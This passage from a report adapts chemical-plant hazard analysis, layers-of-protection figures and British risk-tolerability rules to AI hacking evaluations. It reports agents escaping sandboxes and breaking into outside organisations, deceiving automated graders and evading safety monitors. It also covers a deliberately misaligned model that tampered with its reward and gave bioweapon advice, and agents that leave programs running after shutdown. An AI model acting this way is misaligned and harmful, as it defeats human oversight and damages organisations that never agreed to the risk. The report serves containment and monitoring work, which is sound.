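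A PFD for this monitor would also depend on what happens after a flag. The Mythos 5 run had almost 1,900 actions, so a 1 per cent flag rate means about 19 flags. A rule that ended the run at the first flag would have stopped it eventually. Anthropic still expects the incident would have gone unnoticed, presumably because people would have taken such a small number of flags for false alarms.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also help. OpenAI reports that its current monitor, which does this, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been highly explicit in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. Such a monitor works badly when the agent has convinced itself of a false account of what it is doing, so a laboratory would do better with one monitor that sees the reasoning and another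 that does not.

Both companies ran these tests on incidents they already understood, and Anthropic built its live monitor in response to such incidents. The results show that the monitors can detect those attacks, but are a poor basis for estimating how often the monitors would miss a new one.

### Why a second monitor adds less than it seems

If one monitor misses 10 per cent of attempts, two such monitors that fail independently would together miss 1 per cent. That would reduce the risk of the invented campaign from 3.3 to about 0.5 per cent. But if the second monitor misses half of the attempts that the first one misses, the pair misses 5 per cent and the risk is still 2.0 per cent.

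Monitors built on language models probably share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. The correlation was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

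Using a different type of program may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that both made errors in the same places, so passing work from one to the other helped only slightly. Agreement between monitors is not much reassurance either, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes, a shared error can be perfectly consistent and leave no contradiction to find.

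These studies involved answering questions and grading work, not watching an agent for signs of escape, so the correlation between monitors could be higher or lower than the studies found. An analyst who followed Primatech's strict rule for safeguards with a common cause of failure would credit only one of two monitors built on similar models. That may be too strict, but it is safer than multiplying the monitors' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

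The same problem affects safety training. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion times if the failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques would add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques with seven general ways they could fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures were shared. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the others.

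OpenAI likewise wants several overlapping and independent controls for each security purpose, and says nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. For its riskiest tests, it now uses one set of network restrictions around the sandbox and another around the computing cluster. The two sets are more likely to be independent than two monitors reading the same text, provided different people configure them and neither depends on a service the agent can reach.

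### How chemical plants plan for deliberate attackers

Computers now run most chemical plants, so a hacker who took over the control system could make several safeguards fail at once. A hazard analysis that covers such attacks is called a cyber PHA. The 2016 edition of the main standard for automatic shutdown systems in process plants added a requirement to assess the security risks of those systems, according to *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018).

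*Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) describes a simple method that starts from a finished HAZOP. For each scenario, the team asks whether an attacker in control of the plant's computers could cause it and also disable every safeguard. If there is at least one safeguard the attacker cannot disable, such as a mechanical relief valve, the team moves on to the next scenario. If the attacker could do both, the team either sets a computer security standard based on how bad the consequence would be or recommends a safeguard that an attacker cannot disable.

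Marszal's example is a reactor that needs injections of cool hydrogen to keep from overheating. If the hydrogen stops, the reaction can run away until the vessel and its pipes melt. The HAZOP listed two operator alarms and an automatic shut-off as safeguards, but all three depended on computers. A relief valve would not stop this reaction. Marszal's solution is a second temperature sensor that closes the shut-off valve through a simple electrical relay, with no computer in between.

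This method does not use the probability of an attack. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) explains that an initial security assessment usually sets the likelihood to one. A method from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, likewise assumes that anyone who targets a critical system can and will sabotage it. More detailed assessments do estimate likelihoods, but only after the industry has worked out what would happen if the attacker succeeded.

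The standards also define security levels by the attacker a system should withstand. Level 2 assumes an attacker with simple means, few resources and generic skills, while level 4 assumes one with sophisticated means, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation. A laboratory could describe a sandbox in the same way. "This model failed to get out in 200 hours of supervised attempts" is more informative than "PFD 0.01", and it shows that the claim may not apply to the next model.

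Marszal's questions are easy to adapt to the invented evaluation. The team assumes that the agent controls the practice machine and is trying to get out.

| Safeguard | Could the agent defeat it? | Credit as a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that state the scope | Yes, by ignoring them | None |
| Timer on the agent's own machine | Yes | None |
| Timer outside the environment | Only after getting out | Limits how long an escape lasts |
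| Monitor that reads the agent's reasoning | Possibly, because the agent writes what the monitor reads | None on its own |
| Monitor outside the environment that reads only network traffic | Less easily | Some, if staff have tested it with this model |
| Person on duty | Not directly, but the person relies on the monitor's alerts | None beyond the monitor's |
| Block on outside traffic | Only through a flaw or a set-up mistake | Yes, after a test from inside |

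A sandbox usually cannot be as isolated as Marszal's relay, because the agent needs a connection to the computers that run the model. Anthropic now asks its partners to allow only that connection by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

### Using LOPA without trusting the figures

LOPA's rules for deciding what counts as a layer are useful even if nobody believes the numbers. Applied to Anthropic's tests, they would have shown only one layer between the agent and the internet. That is clearly too few for an agent instructed to attack, even without calculating a PFD. The rule against counting the same people twice is useful too. Bridges and colleagues let an analyst credit a work group only once in a scenario, so if the partner's engineers configure the block, check it and answer the alerts, they count as one layer.

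A laboratory can use the count to find scenarios with one layer or none, and then judge the strength of the layers separately. It should not use the count to rank scenarios, because a count ignores how strong each layer is, as the exercise on the ammonia store showed.

If the laboratory wants a number, it can follow the cyber reviews and assume that the agent will make an attempt and the monitor will fail. The invented campaign then has a 5 per cent risk, all of it from the chance that the block fails. Quoting a range of 0.5 to 5 per cent would be more honest than quoting 3.3 per cent, and would encourage the laboratory to check the block, which is also the easiest part to improve.

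Published success rates for AI safeguards are a weak substitute for a laboratory's own tests. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns illustrative success rates of 95, 90 and 92 per cent to three safety layers of a caregiving robot. Multiplying the failure rates, as LOPA does, would give a combined failure rate of 1 in 2,500, although the paper uses conditional probabilities. But the 90 per cent figure is explicitly conditional on nobody trying to defeat the layer, so it would not apply to an agent looking for a way round it.

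A laboratory therefore has to estimate its PFDs again for each new model. UK AISI measured how much cheating one of its monitors missed, using examples people had found by hand, and still treats the cheating the monitor detects as a lower bound. A monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 staged attempts for a laboratory to be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 10 per cent of attempts, and 299 out of 299 for fewer than 1 per cent. The result holds only if the staged attempts resemble the ones the new model would make.

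One way to make sandbox tests more realistic is to have the new model attempt the escapes. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has to stop and report if it succeeds. This tests the sandbox against the model it has to contain, but a model that fails in a week of trying might still succeed during thousands of runs.

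Blocked attempts during real evaluations would provide more data. Bridges and colleagues think a plant should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident, but they estimate that the industry reports about two. They count as a near miss any occasion when only the last one or two layers were left. In the invented evaluation, every attempt the monitor stops would be a near miss if the block turned out to be open.

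Changes that make attempts less common belong at the start of the calculation, not among the protection layers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and surrounding software from its released products. A 100-fold reduction in the invented evaluation would lower the expected number of attempts from ten to 0.1. But the instructions would depend on the model's cooperation, so the laboratory would have to measure the effect again with each model.

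Inherently safer design avoids more of these difficulties than better estimates do. If the practice machines have no route to the internet, even through a shared service, the laboratory does not have to estimate how often someone would leave a route open or how well a monitor would watch it.

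## Weighing what an experiment teaches against what it could damage

HAZOP and LOPA cannot show whether making a test safer is worth the knowledge lost, because both take the activity as given. In a LOPA, the tolerable frequency of an accident could be the same for a plant that makes cancer drugs as for one that makes nail varnish. The value of the product matters, if at all, only when someone sets that frequency.

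### What makes a risk tolerable

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) explains how Britain's safety regulator sets limits on risk. It sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefit, barring exceptional reasons, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are "tolerable", which means that society is willing "to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", provided someone is controlling it properly, even if not everyone is happy about it.

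HSE puts numbers on the boundaries only for deaths.

| Risk | Boundary | What HSE concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's death | Above 1 in 1,000 a year | Unacceptable, except for unusual groups |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | Above 1 in 10,000 a year | Unacceptable |
| An accident at one major site that kills 50 or more people | Above 1 in 5,000 a year | Intolerable |
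| Anyone's death | Below 1 in a million a year | Broadly acceptable |

HSE admits that its upper limits on risk to individuals "rarely bite", because most industries keep risk well below them and because public concern often matters more. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, even though the historical risk was low.

The limits exist because cost-benefit analysis alone would let a large gain for many people justify almost any risk to a few. Benefits count when a risk is below the limits, and HSE's examples are jobs, cheaper production, convenience and services such as electricity. But society makes this judgement about a whole activity, and the analyst at a particular plant works to the resulting number. A laboratory that borrowed a chemical company's target of 0.00001 a year would have the number without the public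 judgement behind it. The target would also be for deaths, whereas the escapes of 2026 led to stolen data.

### How far to reduce a tolerable risk

British employers must also reduce a tolerable risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The key case, from 1949, concerned the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. The Court of Appeal held that an owner can refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE reads this as a bias towards safety that should grow with the risk. Some of its inspectors use a rule of thumb that a precaution may cost up to three times its benefit when workers are at risk. For risks to the public, HSE gives a factor of two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

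In an example from HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. The chance of this is 1 in 100,000 each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. With a death valued at £1,336,800 (a 2003 figure) and injuries at less, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. This sum is small because the explosion is so unlikely. The checklist then multiplies it by ten, so the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

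This calculation compares a precaution with the harm it would prevent. What the plant makes doesn't matter, except when a business could not exist without a particular design. HSE then cannot reject the design and can only ask how to make it safer. HSE says such cases are rare.

A laboratory could try to count lost knowledge as a production loss under this scheme. HSE lets a company count the cost of a guard that slows a machine down, and a sealed network similarly makes a test less informative. But this approach would leave out the public's interest in the result, because HSE counts only costs that fall on the company.

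HSE's rule on transferred risk fits better. An extractor fan protects workers from fumes but blows them towards the neighbours, so HSE subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the fan's benefit. A sealed test protects companies that the agent might otherwise attack. But if the sealed test misses a dangerous capability, the model may harm other companies after its release, and the laboratory should subtract that risk from the benefit of sealing the test.

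The British rules are under review. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that a 2011 judgment in the country's highest court called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the law. In March 2026 the energy minister, Shanks, told Parliament that the government agreed with a review that had found nuclear regulation slow and overly cautious (*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and asked a panel to report by June on how the nuclear industry applies the tolerability framework. A search did not find the panel's report. HSE is also reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

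British radiation law requires anyone who wants to use ionising radiation in a new way to obtain a finding that the benefit to individuals or society outweighs the possible harm to health. The UK Government now wants an early decision that light water reactors, the most common kind, meet this standard as a class. A laboratory could similarly justify a type of evaluation once and then review only the risks of each test.

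### People who never agreed to the risk

A chemical worker knows about the plant, gets paid and can complain or leave. The organisations that agents broke into in 2026 had none of these protections. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. One victim was a security company that the agent did not know existed. Its scanner had automatically installed the malicious package and run its code.

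HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Its guidance, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also requires companies with sites on land to consider people outside the site. When nobody can say in advance who will be harmed, analysts assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest the plant. A laboratory could assess the risk to a hypothetical small business with weak passwords and no security staff. This would be realistic, because Anthropic's models got into the real organisations with basic techniques, including guessing weak passwords.

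That still leaves the question of who decides how much risk the small business should bear. HSE used the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, as the basis for its limit on accidents that kill 50 people. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers judged the risk only just tolerable after improvements. Not all the residents consented, but people who answered to them made the decision in public.

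AI laboratories have no comparable limit. If a laboratory sets its own, it decides how much risk other people should bear for a test that benefits the laboratory. It could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the limit before the test and promising to pay for any damage. Compensation would shift some of the outsiders' loss to the laboratory, but it cannot make stolen data secret again.

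There is also a good argument for a strict limit on tests that have not started. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical site if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with altering an existing site, and redesigning a test before it starts is also fairly cheap.

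### Reviewing pathogen research for its benefits

Biologists sometimes alter a virus to learn how it might become more dangerous, which could help people prepare for a pandemic or start one. The American government has long reviewed such experiments, and its rules changed on 20 July 2026 with the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

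- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or helping it spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes needs a review. The researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A single national review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, if possible within 90 days. If the work later seems to meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

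Benefit plays a limited part in the "risk-benefit assessment". The national body's main job is to check that a project is not in the banned category. The policy has no scale for comparing a benefit such as a vaccine with a harm such as an outbreak, and the body has to write its own criteria. A footnote says that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, but the policy also states that in clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary with the same title, describes the banned work as having the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". For the most dangerous experiments, the government has largely done the weighing in advance, as HSE does with its unacceptable region.

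Critics object to the policy for different reasons. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes specialists who think the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports a similar warning from the American Society for Microbiology. Opponents of the research had complained for months that the government was too slow. Reason (2025) found that the deadlines for new rules had passed and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, still seemed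 to be paying for risky work.

The new system is only partly in place. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the national review body, and it is unclear whether they did. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded research stays in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the reviews are working. A Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board.

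An AI laboratory could also require a written assessment and reviewers without conflicts of interest. The list of outcomes would be harder to copy, because biologists know roughly which changes make a virus more dangerous, while a capability test is meant to find out what a model can do. The policy also works mainly through federal grants, which give the government little control over companies that pay for their own tests.

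The two sides disagree about the benefit as well as the risk. The NIH's director has said that this research "does not protect us from pandemics", while the microbiologists think it helps people respond to them. They disagree partly about whether the results would change what anyone does, which also determines how much an AI test is worth.

### Live internet or a sealed network: an invented comparison

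Information has value when it leads to a better decision. If a test reveals that a model can break into company networks, the laboratory can strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. If the laboratory would do the same whatever the result, the test has little practical value.

Suppose a laboratory can run a hacking test with live internet access or on a sealed network. All the figures here are invented. If the model has a dangerous capability, the live test detects it 90 per cent of the time and the sealed test 70 per cent. As in the earlier example, the agent tries to leave the scope in ten of 2,000 runs. The chance of at least one outside incident is then about 65 per cent in the live test, where only a monitor can stop the agent, and 3.3 per cent in the sealed test, which also has the monitor.

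Let V be the value of detecting the capability and L the loss from an outside incident. If the model certainly has the capability, live access is better when:

0.90V − 0.65L > 0.70V − 0.033L

0.20V > 0.617L

V > 3.1L

Live access is therefore worthwhile only if detecting the capability is worth at least about three times the loss from an incident. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

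| Change | Detection must be worth at least |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 times the loss |
| The seal never fails | 3.3 times |
| The seal has a 10% chance of being open, instead of 5% | 2.9 times |
| The sealed test detects 85% | 12 times |
| The sealed test detects 50% | 1.5 times |
| The monitor misses 1% of attempts, instead of 10% | 0.5 times |
| The laboratory stops the whole campaign at the first alarm | 0.5 times |
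| The model has only a 10% chance of having the capability | 31 times |
| Every escape causes a separate loss | 4.8 times |

The quality of the seal hardly affects this choice, because even a seal that is open 10 per cent of the time prevents most incidents. The quality of the monitor matters much more, since the monitor is the only safeguard in the live test. Stopping at the first alarm appears to help as much as a monitor ten times better, and requires far fewer resources. But the row is based on the assumptions that an early stop loses no information and that the monitor can detect the agent's method.

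V divided by L is the most uncertain input and often determines the answer. Live access is the better choice in every row if detection is worth 1,000 times the loss, and in none if it is worth a tenth of the loss. Between those extremes, the laboratory should first measure how much more the live test detects than the sealed one, because if they detect the same amount, no value of V can justify opening the connection. It could estimate the difference by running both tests on older models whose abilities it already knows, preferably with a person watching the live test.

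The inequality gives equal weight to a pound lost by a stranger and a pound gained by the laboratory or the public. HSE's factors are one way to correct this. Sealing the network loses 0.20V of information and prevents 0.617L of expected loss. With a factor of ten, for a high risk to the public, the laboratory could refuse to seal the network only if V were more than about 31 times L. HSE is also wary of a close result when the inputs are uncertain by a factor of three or more, and allowing for a factor of three would raise the threshold to about 93 times. HSE's factors come from judgements about injuries and deaths, so a laboratory would have to justify its own factors.

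An experiment would have to meet a limit on the risk to outsiders before anyone weighed its value against its possible damage. If the limit were a 1 per cent chance of an incident per campaign, the live test, at 65 per cent, would fail however valuable its result. The sealed test, at 3.3 per cent, would also fail until someone checked the connection from inside.

### Experiments with less to lose

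For flammable substances, HSE advises avoiding storage, using less or switching to a safer substance, and otherwise improving the storage. A laboratory has versions of the first three options, but each makes the experiment somewhat less realistic.

An experiment can avoid using real systems altogether. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment to find out what would happen if it did not remove flawed training tasks. The company deliberately made a model worse by training it on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on, then placed it in scenarios based partly on that summer's incidents. Whenever the model used a tool, a second language model wrote the response that a real computer might have given, so no commands actually ran.

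The deliberately trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its reward system, give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on a version of the model from before this training and on several public models, and none behaved as badly. The experiment produced evidence about a possible cause of the real incidents without putting any outside organisation at risk.

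Simulated tools are better for finding out what a model is willing to do than what it can do. When a language model makes up a server's replies, they cannot show whether an attack would have worked on a real server, and they might show a break-in that was impossible. The agent may also notice inconsistencies and stop taking the scenario seriously. Claude Mythos 5 carried out a real attack after persuading itself that its surroundings were staged, so an agent could behave better or worse in a simulation than elsewhere. Simulation also does not remove the hazard, because the laboratory still has a model that it trained to misbehave, and outsiders are protected only while nobody connects that model to real tools.

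The laboratory can also use less of the hazard by running the test fewer times. If the invented campaign had 200 runs instead of 2,000, it would have about one attempt to leave the scope instead of ten. The chance of an outside incident in the live version would fall from 65 to about 10 per cent. How much the laboratory loses depends on what it is looking for:

- If the model succeeds in 10 per cent of runs, 2,000 runs measure this to within about 1.3 percentage points and 200 runs to within about four. Either is enough to show that the capability exists.
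- If the model succeeds once in 1,000 runs, 2,000 runs have an 86 per cent chance of revealing it and 200 runs only 18 per cent.

Rehearsing an experiment with a weaker model is like substituting a safer substance. The rehearsal can reveal dead targets, unsolvable tasks and open connections with less danger to outsiders. But it cannot show what the new model can do, and a rehearsal without incidents offers little reassurance. When the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models with internet access, one caused almost all the trouble. HSE accepts that a company must sometimes use a more dangerous ingredient because nothing else will make the product. Similarly, a laboratory that wants to know the abilities of its strongest model has to test that model.

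The laboratory could also test in stages, starting with the sealed network and opening the connection only if the sealed test finds nothing. Suppose the live test would detect everything the sealed one does, and more. If the model has the capability, the laboratory needs the second stage only 30 per cent of the time. It still detects the capability 90 per cent of the time, but the chance of an outside incident falls from 65 to about 22 per cent. If the model does not have the capability, the laboratory always goes on to the live stage and takes the full risk to learn that the capability is absent.

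Giving the agent a stored copy of the software and web pages it is likely to need could make the second stage unnecessary. If the copy raised the sealed test's detection rate from 70 to 85 per cent, live access would be justified only if detection were worth at least 12 times the loss.

Anthropic, which had called for a debate on how to weigh realism against risk, allows exceptions to its default of no internet access. For unreleased models, it works with the outside evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. This condition is sensible because monitoring matters so much in a live test. But Anthropic has not addressed the harder question of how much a test must gain from internet access to qualify for an exception.

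### The risk of not testing

A laboratory could also avoid the risk by cancelling the test. In the invented example, the sealed test is better than no test if detection is worth more than about a twentieth of the loss from an incident (0.033 / 0.70). Even the live test is better than no test if detection is worth 0.72 times the loss. The main reason to reject live access is that a sealed test is available.

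Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the capability, and neither test gives false alarms. A sealed test that finds nothing lowers this to 23 per cent, and a live test to 9 per cent. Without a test it stays at 50 per cent. If the laboratory then assumes the model has the capability and applies its strictest safeguards, the public is safer but legitimate users may lose access to something harmless. If it instead assumes the model lacks the capability, criminals may discover the capability first.

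Pauses have a similar drawback. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them once it had new rules for its partners. A developer that stops testing for long has to delay its releases or make them with less information.

Running an uncontained test is more dangerous than releasing an untested model, because a released model normally has classifiers and monitoring. But a laboratory that stopped testing would gradually know less about whether those safeguards were strong enough.

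## Who runs the review, when, and with what power to stop a test

A hazard review prevents accidents only if people act on it. Taylor's analyses had predicted half of the major accidents in that study, but nobody prevented them. Chemical companies therefore have rules about when a review happens, who carries out its recommendations and who can stop the work. AI laboratories adopted parts of this system in 2026, mostly after the incidents.

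### The rules around a plant's review

A company normally does its first HAZOP during design, to find mistakes in the drawings while they are still cheap to change. The American process safety rule also requires a pre-start-up safety review before any hazardous chemical enters a new plant. The company must confirm that the equipment matches the design, that staff have procedures and training, and that it has dealt with the recommendations of the hazard analysis. The open connection in Irregular's test environments was a difference between the design and what people built, which this kind of review is meant to catch.

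Once the plant is running, changes to it go through a procedure called management of change. For each one, the company records the technical reason, the effect on safety, any new procedures, how long the change will last and who authorised it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump with the same specification as the old one, but it covers temporary changes as well as permanent ones. Before the Flixborough explosion, staff had temporarily bypassed one of the plant's reactors with an improvised pipe, and nobody had properly assessed the risk.

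Many companies also let any worker stop a dangerous-looking job without first asking a manager. The 14 elements of the American rule do not include this authority.

| In a plant | Equivalent in an AI laboratory | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP during design | The laboratory and its partner review the environment before building it | No published example |
| Start-up check | Someone tests the isolation and solves the task before the first run | Yes, at Anthropic and its partners |
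| Management of change | A new model, host, network path or shared service leads to a new review | In part |
| Tracked actions | Each recommendation has an owner and a deadline | Published plans mostly give neither |
| Renewal at least every five years | A full review at least once a year | No published schedule |
| Authority to stop | The person on duty can end a run without asking | Yes, at OpenAI |

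Laboratories may have internal procedures that they have not published.

Someone from outside the team that wants the test results should lead the review, since that team may be trying to finish before a model's release date. The meeting also needs someone who can approve a delay or a more expensive design. If an outside partner hosts the environment, one named person from each organisation should sign the start-up check, so that neither can assume the other has closed the connection.

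### What Anthropic changed

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself. The main ones are:

- Verify the isolation of the environment before every evaluation, and keep the keys for accessing the model outside it.
- Confirm that the task can be solved in principle.
- State the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt.
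- Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it leaves the scope.

The company wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the claim is false, and the agent may conclude that the websites it sees are simulated. The instruction applies whether or not the connection is open.

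Anthropic's nearest equivalent to management of change came earlier and concerned training. Models train on tasks in environments much like those used for evaluation, and a model can learn to cheat if a task is broken. By spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It wrote a common specification, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training.

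During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Automated monitors had already flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed those flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A HAZOP team makes a similar decision when it writes that existing safeguards are good enough, so it should record its reasons.

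The freeze did not prevent that summer's incidents. Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Even a well-staffed review does not protect systems left out of its scope.

### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI published a plan after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its technical controls bar high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for cached web content that specific tests need. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. It is adding tripwires (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them) and programs that regularly check whether the controls still work.

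Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when on-call staff correctly identified the activity but let the run continue.

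The plan also calls for clearer rules on who may pause a test, isolate a system, approve notifying outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI is still developing some of the tools, including one to halt all evaluations of a given type at once and one to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page.

If notification and assessment each took the full 30 minutes, the agent in the invented evaluation could run 360 commands before the pause. The case for an automatic pause therefore applies here too.

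### How much of this a HAZOP would have recommended

| Change | Would a HAZOP action list have included it? |
|---|---|
| Verify isolation before every evaluation | Yes, under MORE traffic than none |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Yes, under NO solution |
| State the scope in every prompt | Yes, under PART OF the text |
| Phrase the scope as an instruction | Probably not, unless someone knew how agents react to false claims |
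| Monitor during the run | Yes, under LATE alert |
| Restrict or replace shared services | Yes, under MORE connections than planned |
| End a run when nobody responds | Yes, under NO response |
| Pause unless staff can show that an alert is false | Only if the team asked what the right response was |
| Add a second, independent layer of network isolation | More likely from a LOPA |
| Halt every evaluation of one type at once | More likely from an STPA |
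| Have the model attack its own sandbox | Unlikely, because a HAZOP studies the design on paper |
| Change how models are trained | No |

A HAZOP could plausibly have produced half of these changes, including those that take the fewest resources. The comparison has the same hindsight problem as the invented worksheet.

### Making it easy to stop and hard to restart

Staff may hesitate to stop an expensive test over what could be a false alarm. In the invented evaluation, the campaign takes 200 hours, so pausing all 40 simultaneous runs for an hour adds 0.5 per cent to its length. Ten such false alarms would add 5 per cent. That delay is short enough that the laboratory can let anyone on duty, including the partner's staff, pause the campaign without permission.

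Developers can also stop work on a larger scale. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of cheating, and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared.

Stopping an agent may leave its work running. Lu (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an agent may have delegated tasks to other agents, scheduled actions for later or started programs that run independently. Stopping the agent could also trigger a program it has set up to act when a regular signal from it stops. Lu proposes a "coordinated shutdown", in which the environment keeps a record of everything the agent starts. Agents must not be able to change this record. The shutdown program first disables any task that would start when the agent's signal stops. It also cancels the delegated and scheduled work and withdraws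 the agent's permissions.

Lu would end a run when it threatens the outer boundary, reaches a limit set in advance, or can no longer be monitored adequately. The last condition is easy to overlook because a broken monitor raises no alarms, so the test appears to be going well.

More than one person should have to approve a restart. Before the next run, the laboratory should find the cause of the stop, complete the resulting actions and repeat the start-up check.

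### Tests that change every week

A chemical plant may run for years with few major changes, but an AI laboratory may change its tests every week, and a full HAZOP each time would take too long. At Primatech's rate of roughly two to six hours per node, the five nodes of the invented evaluation would need 10 to 30 hours of meetings, or 60 to 180 person-hours for a team of six, plus preparation. Repeating this every week would take the equivalent of 1.5 to 4.5 full-time employees for a single evaluation.

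Doing it once takes much less work. Even if a laboratory had 40 such environments and each needed 180 person-hours, the total would be 7,200 person-hours. The engineers whom Anthropic reassigned in the spring could do that in little more than a week, although few of them would be experts on the environments.

A laboratory could do one full review and then a shorter one after any of four defined changes. Plants do not repeat the whole HAZOP after every change either.

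| Change | What to ask again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of one | Which barriers did the team trust because earlier models had failed to get past them? Are the alarms fast enough? |
| A new host for the environment | Who sets up the block on outside traffic, and who has tested it from inside? |
| A new network path | Where does it lead, and who closes it? |
| A new or updated shared service | What can an agent leave there, and what can the service reach? |

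A new exercise on unchanged machines would count as a replacement in kind and need only the start-up check. A new model would never count as a replacement in kind, even if it replaced the old one under the same name, as the UK AI Security Institute's experience with Mythos 5 showed.

Suppose a laboratory makes one change a week for 50 weeks. Thirty are new exercises, which one engineer checks in 15 minutes each. Sixteen each affect a single node, and three people spend two hours on each change. Four are new models, and three people spend four hours on each. These checks take about 150 person-hours. Adding one full HAZOP brings the annual total to roughly 210 to 330 person-hours, compared with 3,000 to 9,000 for a full HAZOP every week. The mix of changes is invented, but the saving would be large under most plausible assumptions.

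In a light review, the people who want to run the test may be tempted to classify a real change as a replacement in kind. Software can make this harder by comparing the new configuration with the reviewed one and blocking the test if a host, path or service differs. Lu suggests going further with an "independent verifier", which checks whether the network control blocked a test connection and repeats the check whenever a relevant part of the environment changes. The verifier uses separately collected network records, so it does not rely on the control's own report.

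Many small changes can also add up to a hazard that no single review reveals. A full review at least once a year would reduce this risk. So would extra attention to set-up and clearing up, which are non-routine work that plants' own reviews often omit.

### Drafting the worksheet with a language model

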